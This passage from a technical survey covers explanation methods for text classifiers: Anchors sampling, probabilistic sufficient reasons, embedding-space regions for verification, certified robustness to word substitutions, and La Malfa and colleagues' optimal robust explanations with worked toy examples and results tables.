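with $\tau = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$ in the original experiments. The two probabilities mean different things. The inner one allows up to 5% of the altered texts to change class. The outer one allows for error in the estimate, because the program sees only a sample and may accept a rule whose true precision is below 95%.

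The search starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time. At each stage, it uses most of its samples on the candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart and keeps the ten best rules.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, examined the published program and found that by default it instead replaces each word outside the rule in the original review with a marker for unknown words, independently and with probability one half. It also looks for the shortest rule rather than the one with the highest coverage, which takes a lot of computation to find.

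They then worked out what this procedure returns for classifiers whose logic is known. Suppose a review is positive exactly when it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!" the program returns both words, as it should. If "very" occurs $m$ times and the rule contains only "good", the class changes only when the coin removes every "very", so

$$\mathrm{prec}(\{\text{good}\}) = 1 - 2^{-m}.$$

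That is 93.75% for four occurrences and 96.9% for five. With five, the rule {good} passes the 95% threshold, so "very" disappears from the explanation even though the classifier still requires it. The actual program did this in most of 100 runs. An AXp that let each free word stay or become a mask would keep one "very", because it must also cover the text with all five masked.

For linear classifiers, Lopardo and colleagues prove that an idealised Anchors, which searches every rule, picks words by their weight multiplied by a factor that is larger for rare words. The real program followed this order only loosely. The overlap between its rule and the predicted one, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either, averaged 0.69 on restaurant reviews and 0.32 on IMDB. For reviews on which the classifier was unsure, it rose to 0.82 and 0.59. When the classifier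 is confident, many short rules pass the threshold, and the program chooses among them more or less at random. The proofs apply to classifiers that count words and ignore their order. For simple neural networks on the same kind of input, experiments suggest that the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each word, takes the place of the weight.

### Which random words?

The unknown-word marker produces unnatural text. The program can instead fill the gaps with BERT, but *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) reports that this takes ten times as long without significantly improving the explanations, and that the sentences are often still meaningless. BERT dates from 2018, and a current language model would produce better sentences but require more computation per sample.

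Fluent replacements also have a drawback. A language model chooses words that suit the surrounding text, so if "good" stays fixed, the rest will tend towards praise. That praise helps raise the precision of {good}, whether or not the classifier relies on "good". The mining-town bank example had the same problem, since "woman" explained a rejection only because no woman there could have a job.

By contrast, Lopardo and colleagues' explainer replaces "great" with a word of the same part of speech and the opposite sentiment, such as "awful", on the grounds that swapping "great" for "amazing" would reveal little. Opposite-sentiment replacements suit their method because it looks for words whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence. An anchor would probably need more words when tested against these replacements than against similar words.

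Precision is also easy to misread, because it is measured on altered copies of a single review. Lopardo and colleagues show a restaurant review with the anchor {great, not, bad, fine}, a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12, meaning that 12% of the reviews in the dataset contain those words. This does not show that 97% of those reviews are classed as positive, since they may be quite different from the altered copies.

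### Probabilistic sufficient reasons

The theoretical literature studies the same idea without the sampling error. A set $X$ is a probabilistic sufficient reason at level $\delta$, or $\delta$-sufficient reason, if

$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\big[\kappa(z) = \kappa(w) \mid z_i = w_i \text{ for all } i \in X\big] \ge \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the required precision; Anchors uses the same symbol for the error rate of the sampling. If the set of permitted texts is finite and each text has a nonzero probability of being drawn, setting $\delta = 1$ gives the strict definition.

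*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example in which a probabilistic explanation is much shorter than a strict one. The classifier has 1,000 yes/no features, all equal to 1 in the input being explained. The first has weight 1,000, each of the others has weight 1, and the weighted sum must reach 1,250. A strict explanation must fix the first feature and 250 others, 251 in total. If only the first is fixed and the rest are set by fair coin flips, the others contribute about 500 on average, and the class stays the same with probability above 0.999999.

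The relaxation does not make the computation easier in general. Fixing one more feature can lower the probability, as fixing "moving" would for the negative review. Bassan, Huang and Katz (*Unifying Formal Explanations*, 2026) trace much of the difficulty to this lack of monotonicity. Even for decision trees, finding a $\delta$-sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed is NP-hard, whereas finding a strict AXp takes polynomial time.

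Linear models are an exception, with a small concession. Subercaseaux and colleagues accept a smallest explanation for some level within $\epsilon$ of the requested $\delta$, since a customer who asked for 95% would hardly object to 94.9997%. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a level at random between $\delta - \epsilon$ and $\delta + \epsilon$.
2. Give each feature a score for how much its observed value supports the class.
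3. Sort the features by score. The $k$ highest-scoring features are always the best $k$ to fix.
4. Use binary search to find the smallest $k$ that reaches the chosen level, estimating each probability from random samples.

Choosing the threshold at random matters because sampling can't reliably tell whether a probability lies just above or just below a threshold, and a random threshold is unlikely to fall that close to one. In a five-feature example from the paper, the probability rises from 1/4 with nothing fixed to 1/2, 7/8 and 1 as the three most supportive features are fixed in turn. The running time is polynomial, but Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge that 500 features already require a lot of computation at $\epsilon = 0.1$ with a 1% chance of failure.

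Their result applies to yes/no features that are each 1 with probability one half. In a bag-of-words model with one such feature for each vocabulary word, a random review would contain about half the vocabulary. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists when features have different probabilities, as they do in text, where "the" appears far more often than "unwatchable".

### What sampling gains and what it misses

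Sampling needs no access to a model's weights, and the altered texts can resemble ones that people write. Ribeiro and colleagues applied Anchors to a translation system and to a program that answers questions about images. They also asked 26 students to predict how a model would behave on new inputs or answer "I don't know". For questions about two images, 93.0% and 98.9% of the predictions students made after seeing one anchor were correct, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% after one LIME explanation. Students made predictions about half as often after an anchor as after a LIME explanation, so the anchors also seem to have helped them recognize where the explanation stopped applying.

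An explanation can pass a probability threshold despite rare counterexamples. In "truly good film", suppose that 1% of a 30,000-word vocabulary has weight −3 and that no other word has a weight below −0.5. Fix "good" and draw the other two words uniformly. Unless a word of weight −3 is drawn, the sum is at least $2 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 1$, so the class stays positive with probability at least $0.99^2 = 98.01\%$. The set {good} therefore passes a 95% threshold, although up to 18 million of the 900 million possible texts are negative. Those exceptions matter little if reviewers choose words roughly as the sampler does, but they matter a great deal if someone is looking for them. La Malfa and colleagues tested Anchors explanations against worst-case changes for this reason. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that two anchors for different classes may apply to the same input.

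*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) combines the two approaches. It establishes how many words can change without changing the class, and beyond that limit it estimates statistically how common counterexamples are. *CluCERT* (2025) instead builds the randomness into the classifier. It creates many versions of a text by masking some words and substituting similar ones, and returns the class that the original classifier gives most often. The output of this averaged classifier changes less abruptly, so it is easier to certify. The certificate applies only to the averaged classifier, and the original one may still change its answer when a single word changes.

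## When a word is a vector: regions of embedding space

A neural network computes with vectors, so a verifier takes the allowed inputs as constraints on real numbers, usually a lowest and a highest value for each. A list of substitute words doesn't have this form, so researchers let each free word's vector move within a region of embedding space. The proof then covers every point in the region, though almost none of those points is the vector of a word.

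### Fixing or freeing a whole vector

Let $x_i \in \mathbb{R}^d$ be the vector of the word at position $i$, and let its perturbation set $B_i$ be the region in which that vector may move when the word is free. If $f$ is the network, a set $X$ of positions is sufficient for class $c$ when

$$\forall x': \ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x'_i = x_i) \ \land \bigwedge_{i \notin X} (x'_i \in B_i)\Big] \rightarrow f(x') = c.$$

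La Malfa and colleagues define their explanations this way. Their word vectors have five coordinates, so a 50-word text gives the network 250 numbers. It has only 50 features, because a word's five coordinates are either all fixed or all allowed to vary.

Fixing coordinates separately would produce explanations that make no sense for text. In the toy review "a dull but moving film", the vector of "dull" is (−2.0, 0.4). An explanation might fix the first coordinate at −2.0 and free the second. In a trained embedding, probably no other word has exactly the same first coordinate, so fixing it would be enough to identify "dull" among real words. But the verifier would still have to check a line of points that belong to no word.

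### Why unlimited freedom gives the trivial explanation

Pixel values have a fixed range, from black to white, but the coordinates of a word vector have no natural limits. The toy review has a sum of −1, and a review counts as positive only if its sum is above 0. When any vocabulary word could fill a free position, the only explanation was the whole review. Allowing any vector includes the vectors of those words, so the whole review is still the only explanation.

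This wouldn't happen if the network ignored a word, or if the word's influence levelled off before it changed the class. La Malfa and colleagues argue that neither can be relied on in a continuous input space with many dimensions, and that letting word vectors vary without limit would usually give the trivial explanation.

Even a fairly small region can rule out any explanation shorter than the whole text. This happened with the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" when each free vector could move by at most 0.1. Enlarging the region can only add counterexamples, so letting the vectors move any distance must give the same result for that review.

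### Balls, hulls and boxes

The simplest region is the $\epsilon$-ball, which contains every vector within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original:

$$B_i = \{z \in \mathbb{R}^d : \lVert z - x_i \rVert_p \le \epsilon\}.$$

The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure distance. With Euclidean distance, the region is a ball. If distance is instead the largest change in any one coordinate, the region is a cube, like the range around each pixel in the image work. In 300 dimensions, the corners of that cube are $\sqrt{300} \approx 17$ times as far from the word, in Euclidean distance, as the centres of its faces.

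In the toy review, each free word can raise the sum by at most $\epsilon$, and the class stays negative as long as the total rise is no more than 1.

| $\epsilon$ | Words that can be free together | Words that must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 5 |

At $\epsilon = 0.3$, any two words form an abductive explanation, including "a" and "film". The ball around each word's embedding has the same radius, and this classifier treats every position alike, so fixing "dull" has the same effect as fixing any other word. A network with more layers is more sensitive to some positions than to others, so the choice of which words to fix would matter. The radius would still be unrelated to which other words a writer could have used in each position.

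The alternative is to build the region from actual words, using the word and its nearest neighbours in the embedding. The convex hull of their vectors is the set of all weighted averages of those vectors, and it is the smallest convex region that contains them. It fits the words tightly, but describing it exactly takes a lot of computation. Casadio and colleagues report that the computation needed to construct the hull of $p$ points in $m$ dimensions grows like $p^{m/2}$, which is a 181-digit number for 16 words in 300 dimensions.

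The $k$-nearest-neighbour box takes much less computation. For each coordinate, it records the smallest and largest values found among the neighbours. If $N_i$ contains the word and its neighbours, and $E(u)_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the vector of $u$, then

$$B_i = \prod_{j=1}^{d} \Big[\min_{u \in N_i} E(u)_j,\ \max_{u \in N_i} E(u)_j\Big].$$

Every verifier accepts boxes. La Malfa and colleagues used them for most of their explanations because verification was faster and the number of neighbours was easier to interpret and adjust than a radius.

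### Where the box came from

Two groups introduced regions of this kind in September 2019, to prove that no permitted rewording could change a classifier's prediction. Jia and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace each word with any of up to eight near neighbours. They excluded substitutes that made a text less plausible according to a language model, but the median film review in the IMDB collection still had $10^{31}$ permitted versions. They drew a box around the vectors of each word's substitutes to get the ranges that interval bounds need.

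The bounds were useful only for networks that had undergone certified training, which minimises the upper bound on the error over the boxes as well as the error on the text as written. Ordinary training minimises only the error on the text as written. The table shows the results for convolutional networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The first figure is the share of reviews that a network still classified correctly after a search for harmful substitutions, and the second is the share for which the bounds proved that no such substitution exists.

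| Training | Correct after attack | Proved correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly reworded texts added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true share of robust reviews lies between the two figures. Certified training made them nearly equal but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Checking the 1,000 certificates took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

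Such a certificate makes the empty set sufficient, so an explanation of the certified network over these boxes would be empty for about three-quarters of the reviews.

The arrangement of the word vectors also mattered, because a box fits a group of vectors loosely when they lie along a diagonal. Jia and colleagues added a layer that transforms each word's vector before the program draws the box, and trained it to make the boxes fit more tightly. Without that step, no convolutional network could be proved correct on more than 52.2% of the reviews used for tuning.

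Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limited the attacker to $\delta$ substitutions. Separate boxes would be wasteful here, since they also contain texts in which every word has changed. Huang and colleagues instead took the convex hull of whole sentences, made up of the original and each version with one replacement. To allow two replacements, they doubled each version's distance from the original. If $x$ is the original and $a$ and $b$ are the changes made by two replacements, then

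$$x + a + b = \tfrac{1}{2}(x + 2a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x + 2b),$$

so the sentence with both replacements lies halfway between two corners of the enlarged hull. A program doesn't have to construct the hull, because the first layer's sums reach their extremes at the corners. It runs each corner through that layer and uses intervals from there on.

An explanation has no such limit on substitutions, because all its free words may change together. A separate region for each position therefore suits it, and the only waste is inside each region.

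### A corner that is not a word

Suppose a review consists of the single word "good", and either of two other words may replace it. The classifier computes $x + 2y$ from the word's vector $(x, y)$ and returns "positive" if the result is above 0.4.

| Point | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 0.2) | 1.4 |
| nice | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.6 |
| solid | (1.2, −0.3) | 0.6 |
| corner of the box | (0.8, −0.3) | 0.2 |

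All three words pass. Every point in their convex hull also passes, because the score of a weighted average is the same weighted average of the scores and can't fall below 0.6. The empty set is therefore sufficient over the three words and over the hull.

The box runs from 0.8 to 1.2 in the first coordinate and from −0.3 to 0.4 in the second. The class changes at its corner (0.8, −0.3), which combines the first coordinate of "nice" with the second coordinate of "solid". Points where the class changes make up less than 4% of the box, and none of them is a word, but one is enough to make the proof fail. "Good" therefore has to stay fixed, and a reader sees it highlighted as if some permitted substitute could have changed the class.

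A better verifier would not help here, because the corner is a real counterexample to the statement about the box, not an inconclusive result caused by loose interval bounds.

If a set of words is sufficient over the boxes, it is also sufficient for every text whose free words have vectors inside those boxes. Similarly, *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) proves that a robustness guarantee over a continuous region implies one for the words in it, but that the converse is generally false. Huang and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they verify a larger region than the one they care about.

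A minimal abductive explanation over the boxes always contains an explanation over the words, but it may not be minimal over the words, because it can include some that are unnecessary when only real substitutes are allowed. A program can sometimes find these extra words by testing the actual substitutes, which is easy with three words and infeasible with $10^{31}$ combinations. A contrastive explanation over the boxes may fail for real text. For example, moving "good" within its box can change the class even when no actual substitute does.

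### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between regions and texts the embedding gap. In the narrow sense, it means that most vectors don't correspond to any text. They also use the term when an embedding places texts with different meanings close together.

Such cases are common because many embeddings are trained to place words that occur in similar contexts near one another. People write "the film was good" and "the film was bad" in similar contexts, so "good" and "bad" can end up as neighbours. Jia and colleagues chose substitutes using vectors adjusted to keep opposites apart, but chains of neighbours still connected opposites. When they grouped all words linked by such chains, one group held 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

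A region around "good" that contains "bad" is plainly wrong for robustness, since the classifier is supposed to tell them apart, but it is less clearly wrong for an explanation. If "bad" is a possible replacement, "good" will probably have to stay fixed, and the explanation correctly shows that the decision depends on it. With embeddings trained on the sentiment task, like those of La Malfa and colleagues, the region around "good" may contain nothing negative, so the explanation may leave out "good" even though a reader would consider it decisive. The embedding therefore affects which words are highlighted even before the classifier's later layers process the input.

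Other texts with the same meaning lie outside the region. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that a guarantee around "the movie was good" may cover "the film was nice", but not "an enjoyable thriller". That last phrase has fewer words and a different structure, so no word-by-word substitution produces it. Enlarging the region would bring in more unrelated words but still not this phrase.

A region can also be so small that it contains no text except the original. A verifier may then succeed on every region in a test set without proving anything about sentences outside that set.

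### Measuring the gap and narrowing it

Casadio and colleagues propose reporting how much text a region holds along with how often verification succeeds. They call the share of regions that a verifier can prove "verifiability". Their measure of "generalisability" takes a set $V$ of vectors of other suitable sentences and counts how many fall inside the regions $S_1, \dots, S_n$:

$$G = \frac{|V \cap (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n)|}{|V|}.$$

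They also introduce a measure of embedding error, for cases in which a verified region contains a sentence that belongs to a different class.

They studied two tasks in which a wrong answer could do harm. One was to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, using 6,800 variations on "Are you a robot?" and similar queries. The other was to recognise medical questions, using 2,917 queries. In both tasks, small $\epsilon$-balls contained few other sentences, and enlarging the balls to include more made them harder to verify.

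Casadio and colleagues' main remedy is to build each region from altered versions of a sentence. From "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", a program makes six variants by deleting a word, repeating one, changing the word order, and so on. It then draws a box around the vectors of all seven sentences. Other variants contain typing errors or come from language models asked to rephrase the sentence. These regions were easier to verify than the balls and more likely to contain other sentences. They compared volumes and concluded that the improvement came partly from the regions' size and partly from their shape.

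Three further steps make the boxes fit better:

- Rotating the data lines up the directions of greatest variation with the sides of the box.
- Clustering splits a large group of sentences so that each cluster gets its own box.
- Shrinking moves one side of a box just far enough to exclude a sentence of the wrong class, choosing the side that loses the fewest wanted sentences.

Rotating the box would solve the problem with "good", "nice" and "solid". The lowest score in a box aligned with the direction in which those three vectors vary most is about 0.57, above the threshold. Shrinking the box is less reliable because it can exclude an unwanted sentence but leave slight variants of it inside. If the network classifies those variants correctly, no verifier can prove that the whole box belongs to the other class.

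Training the network on the worst points within these boxes increased verifiability more than training on balls or adding the altered sentences to the training data. This suggests that the choice of region matters as much during training as during the proof.

The generalisability score depends on the sentences in $V$, which Casadio and colleagues generated with the same kinds of alterations they used to build the regions. A high score shows that the regions include other typing errors and rephrasings of those kinds, but it is weaker evidence that they include what users will type. The measure also relies on the alterations preserving the meaning, which they don't always do. One of the language models rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the speaker is human.

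### Is distance the right idea?

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska both worked on the explanation method that produced the Lord of the Rings example, but they object to distance in embedding space as a standard of robustness for language. They argue that it tests only small substitutions, while people care whether a model handles negation, mixed feelings or sarcasm.

They tested this on small networks trained to classify film reviews. Some were trained with interval bounds over cubes of radius 0.001 or 0.01. The test sentences, such as one calling a film "not very bad", came from templates. Each figure is the average accuracy of 20 networks.

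| Network and phenomenon | Ordinary training | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, negation | 40.3% | 38.5% | 42.5% |
| Convolutional, negation | 37.5% | 49.5% | 47.2% |
| Fully connected, mixed sentiment | 47.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |
| Convolutional, mixed sentiment | 47.6% | 54.0% | 44.9% |

Guessing would score about 50%. Robust training helped the convolutional networks with negation, though not enough to beat guessing, and it made the fully connected networks much worse at mixed sentiment. The ordinary networks, trained without it, were about 90% accurate on standard test reviews but already failed on negation. BERT, also without robust training, scored 79% on the negation templates. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that its extensive pre-training on text accounts for most of the difference.

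One proposed standard uses linguistic rules instead of distance. A rule such as "negate the sentence" produces a set of new sentences, which may differ from the original in length and correct label. A model meets the standard if its average accuracy on these sentences is at most a small amount $\tau$ below its usual accuracy.

This is closer to what people want from a language model, but it can't simply replace the regions in the definition of sufficiency. An average allows exceptions, which sufficiency rules out. Negation is also supposed to change the class, while an abductive explanation concerns what keeps it the same. A finite set of templates that preserve the class could serve as the set of alternatives, with a program checking every sentence they generate. The proof would then apply to real sentences, but only those the templates cover.

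### Sentence embeddings and contextual vectors

The regions defined for single words require each word to have its own vector. Casadio and colleagues' experiments instead use an encoder such as Sentence-BERT to turn the whole sentence into a single vector, which a small classifier then assigns to a class. One advantage is that sentences of different lengths can share a region. But no part of the vector belongs to any particular word, so fixing some coordinates doesn't fix any of the words.

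Explaining such a decision in words requires knowing where the encoder places every text that keeps the chosen words. With separate word vectors, ten boxes, each built around the vectors of five words, cover all $5^{10}$ combinations, nearly ten million texts. With a sentence encoder, a box around the vectors of a thousand of those texts may miss the rest. The proof also covers only the small classifier and takes the encoder's output as given.

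Contextual vectors cause a different problem. In a two-word review, for example, "good" might have the value 2 and "film" the value 0. An attention layer replaces each value with the average of the two, so both become 1. The classifier uses only the new value in the second position and returns "positive" if it is above 0.

Suppose an explanation fixes the contextual value of "film" at 1. The class is then positive whatever happens at the first position, so "film" appears to be sufficient. But if "bad" has the value −2, the review "bad film" gives both positions a contextual value of −1, and the class is negative. The review still contains "film", but the word's contextual value has changed, so the review lies outside the region that the proof covered. An explanation can still use such internal values as features, but it then describes the network's internal state and doesn't guarantee anything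 about the words.

For a claim about words, the regions have to be set before attention mixes information across positions. Jia and colleagues note that a program may process each word's vector separately before drawing the box, but must draw it before the model combines information from different words. Huang and colleagues leave out contextual embeddings. Because the regions are set before attention, the verifier has to follow them through every attention layer, and the bounds loosen along the way. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable result on BERT because the intervals grew exponentially with the number of layers.

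## Optimal robust explanations: the method worked out for sentiment classifiers

Proof methods that fail on BERT can still handle small networks that give each word the same vector in every context. La Malfa and colleagues explained how such networks classified the sentiment of reviews and tweets. As far as they knew, their method was the first for text to prove both that the chosen words were sufficient for the prediction and that no other sufficient set had a lower value under the cost function being minimized. They called the result an optimal robust explanation (ORE).

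### The cheapest sufficient set

An ORE depends on a cost function, which gives each word a positive cost. For a text $(w_1, \dots, w_l)$ whose free words may move within the regions $B_1, \dots, B_l$, a set of positions $X^*$ is an ORE if

$$X^* \in \arg\min_{X \subseteq \{1, \dots, l\}} \ \sum_{i \in X} \mathrm{cost}(w_i) \quad \text{subject to } X \text{ being sufficient over } B_1, \dots, B_l.$$

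The full text is always sufficient, so at least one ORE exists. If the cost function gives every word the same value, an ORE is an explanation with the fewest possible words. A user can also give words different values, for instance to discourage explanations that include uninformative words like "the".

Take the toy review "a dull but moving film", which has a sum of −1 and counts as negative unless the sum rises above 0. Suppose the boxes around its words let each free word raise the sum by at most this much:

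| Word | a | dull | but | moving | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rise | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The class stays the same as long as the free words raise the sum by at most 1 in total. With equal costs, the ORE is {dull, moving}, because "a", "but" and "film" together add at most 0.8 and no other three words can be free together. If "moving" costs 5 and every other word costs 1, {dull, moving} costs 6. The OREs are then "dull" plus any two of "a", "but" and "film", and each costs 3.

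"Moving" is in the first explanation of a negative decision even though it counts towards "positive". It has to stay fixed because its box contains vectors that are even more positive. An ORE identifies words whose values must not change, but not which way each word pushed the classifier.

La Malfa and colleagues prefer short explanations partly because they apply to more texts. They prove that adding words to an explanation never increases its coverage, the probability that a randomly altered text contains all the explanation's words. This holds only when the longer explanation includes every word of the shorter one, so two rare words may well have lower coverage than three common ones.

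To connect OREs with earlier work, they write the whole problem as one formula, $\phi = (B \land N) \rightarrow c$. Here $B$ states that every word's vector lies in its region, $N$ encodes the network, and $c$ states that the output is the predicted class. They prove that an ORE fits three descriptions:

- It is a lowest-cost set of statements of the form "word $i$ has its observed vector" that entails $\phi$, which makes it an abductive explanation.
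- It is a minimum satisfying assignment of $\phi$, meaning a cheapest choice of values for some of the variables that makes $\phi$ true whatever values the others take.
- It is a prime implicant of $\phi$.

The formula has the same form as Gorji and Rubin's encoding of constraints, since inputs outside the regions can't be counterexamples. The second description holds only if the assignment must use the observed vectors, a condition stated in the proof. Otherwise we could give one word a vector outside its region. That would make $B$ false and $\phi$ true, so a single arbitrary word would count as an explanation.

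The third description follows from the positive costs. Removing a word from an ORE gives a set with a lower cost, which can't be sufficient because the ORE has the lowest cost of any sufficient set. Every ORE is therefore an AXp over the chosen regions. Not every AXp is an ORE, though. For the toy review, {a, dull, but} is an AXp but not an ORE when all words have equal costs.

### Counterexamples that change few words

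The first of the two algorithms, the hitting-set loop, proposes a minimum-cost set of words that includes at least one word changed in each counterexample found so far, then uses a verifier to check whether that set is sufficient. La Malfa and colleagues found that this loop often failed to finish on their networks, especially when the regions were large. They sped it up by supplying counterexamples that change only a few words.

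A text with $l$ words has $2^l$ candidate explanations. A counterexample that changes $s$ words rules out every candidate that fixes none of them, which is $2^{l-s}$ candidates, or a share of $2^{-s}$. In the five-word toy review, a counterexample that changes every word's vector rules out only the empty set, one of 32 candidates. A counterexample that changes only the vectors for "dull" and "moving" rules out eight.

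The sufficiency check doesn't ask for a counterexample with few changes, so the one the verifier returns may move every free word a little. La Malfa and colleagues therefore added a random search for sparse adversarial attacks, which are harmful changes to a small number of words:

1. Pick $k$ of the free words at random and compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to each coordinate of their vectors.
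2. Move those coordinates in the direction that most damages the prediction, staying inside the region.
3. Repeat this for many random choices of words and keep the attacks that change the class.
4. Reduce $k$ by one and search again, until $k$ reaches zero or the budget of attempts runs out.

An attack takes much less time than a verifier's search because it only has to run the network and compute gradients. But failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists, so the verifier still has to confirm the final set. La Malfa and colleagues used two verifiers, Marabou and Neurify. Marabou was fast on fully connected ReLU networks but needed a lot of memory for convolutional ones. Neurify, which is based on symbolic intervals, handled convolutional networks more efficiently.

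### Searching for the words that can be free

The second algorithm instead looks for a maximum universal subset, a set of words with the highest total cost that can all vary at once without changing the class. The remaining words are an ORE. La Malfa and colleagues adapted this method from 2012 work by Isil Dillig and colleagues on minimum satisfying assignments.

The program picks a word and explores two branches, one where the word is free and one where it stays fixed. Whenever it frees a word, it drops any remaining word that can no longer be freed as well. It abandons a branch if freeing all the remaining words couldn't beat the best set found so far. For the toy review with equal costs, the search runs as follows.

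| Branch | Words free | Words still to try | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| free "a" | a | but, moving, film | "dull" drops out, since 0.2 + 0.9 exceeds 1 |
| free "but" too | a, but | film | "moving" drops out |
| free "film" too | a, but, film | none | best so far, 3 words |
| free "a", fix "but" | a | moving, film | at most 3 words, abandon |
| fix "a" | none | dull, but, moving, film | at most 4 words, continue |
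| fix "a", free "dull" | dull | none | only 1 word |
| fix "a" and "dull" | none | but, moving, film | at most 3 words, abandon |

The best set is {a, but, film}, so the ORE is {dull, moving}. In the worst case the number of branches doubles with each word, but trying the words in a good order helps the program abandon more branches early. When costs differ, La Malfa and colleagues try the highest-cost words first.

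Five short texts illustrate the effect of sparse attacks. The times are in seconds, and each run had a two-hour limit.

| Text | $\epsilon$ | Hitting-set loop | Loop with sparse attacks | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insanely hilarious! | 0.05 | 87.66 | 8.67 | 47.56 |
| this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected | 0.05 | 114.99 | 10.49 | 0.44 |
| this one is baaaaad movie! | 0.05 | time limit | 79.2 | 0.79 |
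| a tweet about a day of chores | 0.1 | time limit | 1,520.80 | 0.44 |
| a tweet asking for a reply | 0.05 | time limit | 159.11 | 930.83 |

Sparse attacks made the loop about ten times faster on the first two texts and let it finish on the other three. La Malfa and colleagues chose these examples to show explanations that the attacks had made possible, so they are not a random sample. Even so, branch and bound was faster on three of the five, and more than 3,000 times faster on one of them.

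These differences probably arise from where the two algorithms start. The loop starts with no word fixed and has to reject every lower-cost set before it reaches the answer, so long explanations take many rounds. Branch and bound starts with every word as a candidate for freeing. If few words can be free together, it drops most candidates early and finishes quickly.

Once either algorithm has found one ORE, a program can list the others by checking every set of words with the same cost. For a five-word explanation, that is 252 sets in a ten-word text and about 75 million in a 100-word text, so a reader of a long review will usually see one ORE without knowing how many others exist.

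### Results on reviews and tweets

The experiments used SST (a collection of sentences from film reviews), a set of tweets, and IMDB reviews. The networks had three to six layers and at most about 20,000 parameters, and accuracy ranged from roughly 70% to 89%. La Malfa and colleagues selected 40 texts from each collection, half positive and half negative. They deliberately included very strongly worded texts and difficult ones, such as those with double negations, so the results don't estimate performance on typical reviews.

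The networks read at most 50 words of a tweet or SST sentence and 100 of an IMDB review, although the longest IMDB review has 2,315. Each word was represented by a vector of five numbers, a compromise between accuracy and the difficulty of the proofs, so the largest input had 500 numbers.

The next table shows how the length of an explanation and the time to compute it changed with the radius of the $\epsilon$-balls.

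| $\epsilon$ | Length in words | Branch and bound, seconds | Hitting-set loop, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 ± 5 | 8.08 ± 7.9 | 63.70 ± 63.69 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 ± 4.5 | 176.22 ± 175.92 | 339.96 ± 334.66 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 ± 2.5 | 2,539.75 ± 2,539.14 | 3,563.4 ± 3,535.84 |

In most entries, the second number is close to the first, which would be odd for an average and standard deviation. The two numbers look more like the midpoint and half-width of a range. If so, explanations had 0 to 10 words at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 5 to 10 words at $\epsilon = 0.1$, where the hitting-set loop took between 28 and 7,099 seconds (just under two hours). The slowest cases would then have become much slower as the balls grew, but the table wouldn't give the time for a typical text.

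Explanations also grew with $k$, the number of neighbours used to draw a box around each word. The smallest explanation can't get shorter as $k$ increases, because larger boxes can only add counterexamples. La Malfa and colleagues plotted this growth for a 50-word network, and for some values of $\epsilon$ the program reached its time limit without finding an explanation. These failures were one reason they used these boxes for most of their results.

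Many of the paper's explanations look sensible, and it reports that more accurate networks, and networks that read more words, tended to give better ones. Explanations for weaker networks sometimes included words such as "film" and "and". The paper supports this with examples, not with scores or a test on readers. Two networks with 88% and 89% accuracy on SST had different explanations for the same sentence, so an ORE describes one particular network, not the sentence itself.

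They suggest using OREs to find the causes of errors. When one network classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative, they concluded that it had treated "not" as a negative word instead of combining it with "dreadful". They may be right, but the ORE doesn't establish this, because a word it fixes can count against the predicted class, as "moving" did in the toy review.

### Anchors under a worst-case test

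Anchors, the sampling method introduced earlier, looks for words that keep the class the same in nearly all randomly altered texts. La Malfa and colleagues used a verifier to check whether high-precision anchors were also sufficient over boxes. The boxes used 15 neighbours for the fully connected networks and 25 for the convolutional ones.

| Network and texts | Average precision | Share that passed the proof |
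|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

If each figure for the fully connected networks covers 40 texts, only five anchors passed on SST and three on Twitter. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that anchors for convolutional networks are even more brittle. But the convolutional networks were also tested with larger boxes, which make the test harder to pass, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the network from the effect of box size.

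They had expected high-precision anchors to do well because the boxes are small compared with the range of texts the sampler could produce. The sampler used a language model to suggest replacement words, which could be far from the originals in embedding space. But it produced only real words, so an anchor can still fail at a corner of a box that doesn't correspond to any word. The percentages don't distinguish these failures from failures that a real substitute word would cause.

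Even an ORE could have had a precision below 1 in this experiment. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a sufficient set has a precision of exactly 1 if the sampler draws only from inside the boxes, but this sampler also drew words from outside them.

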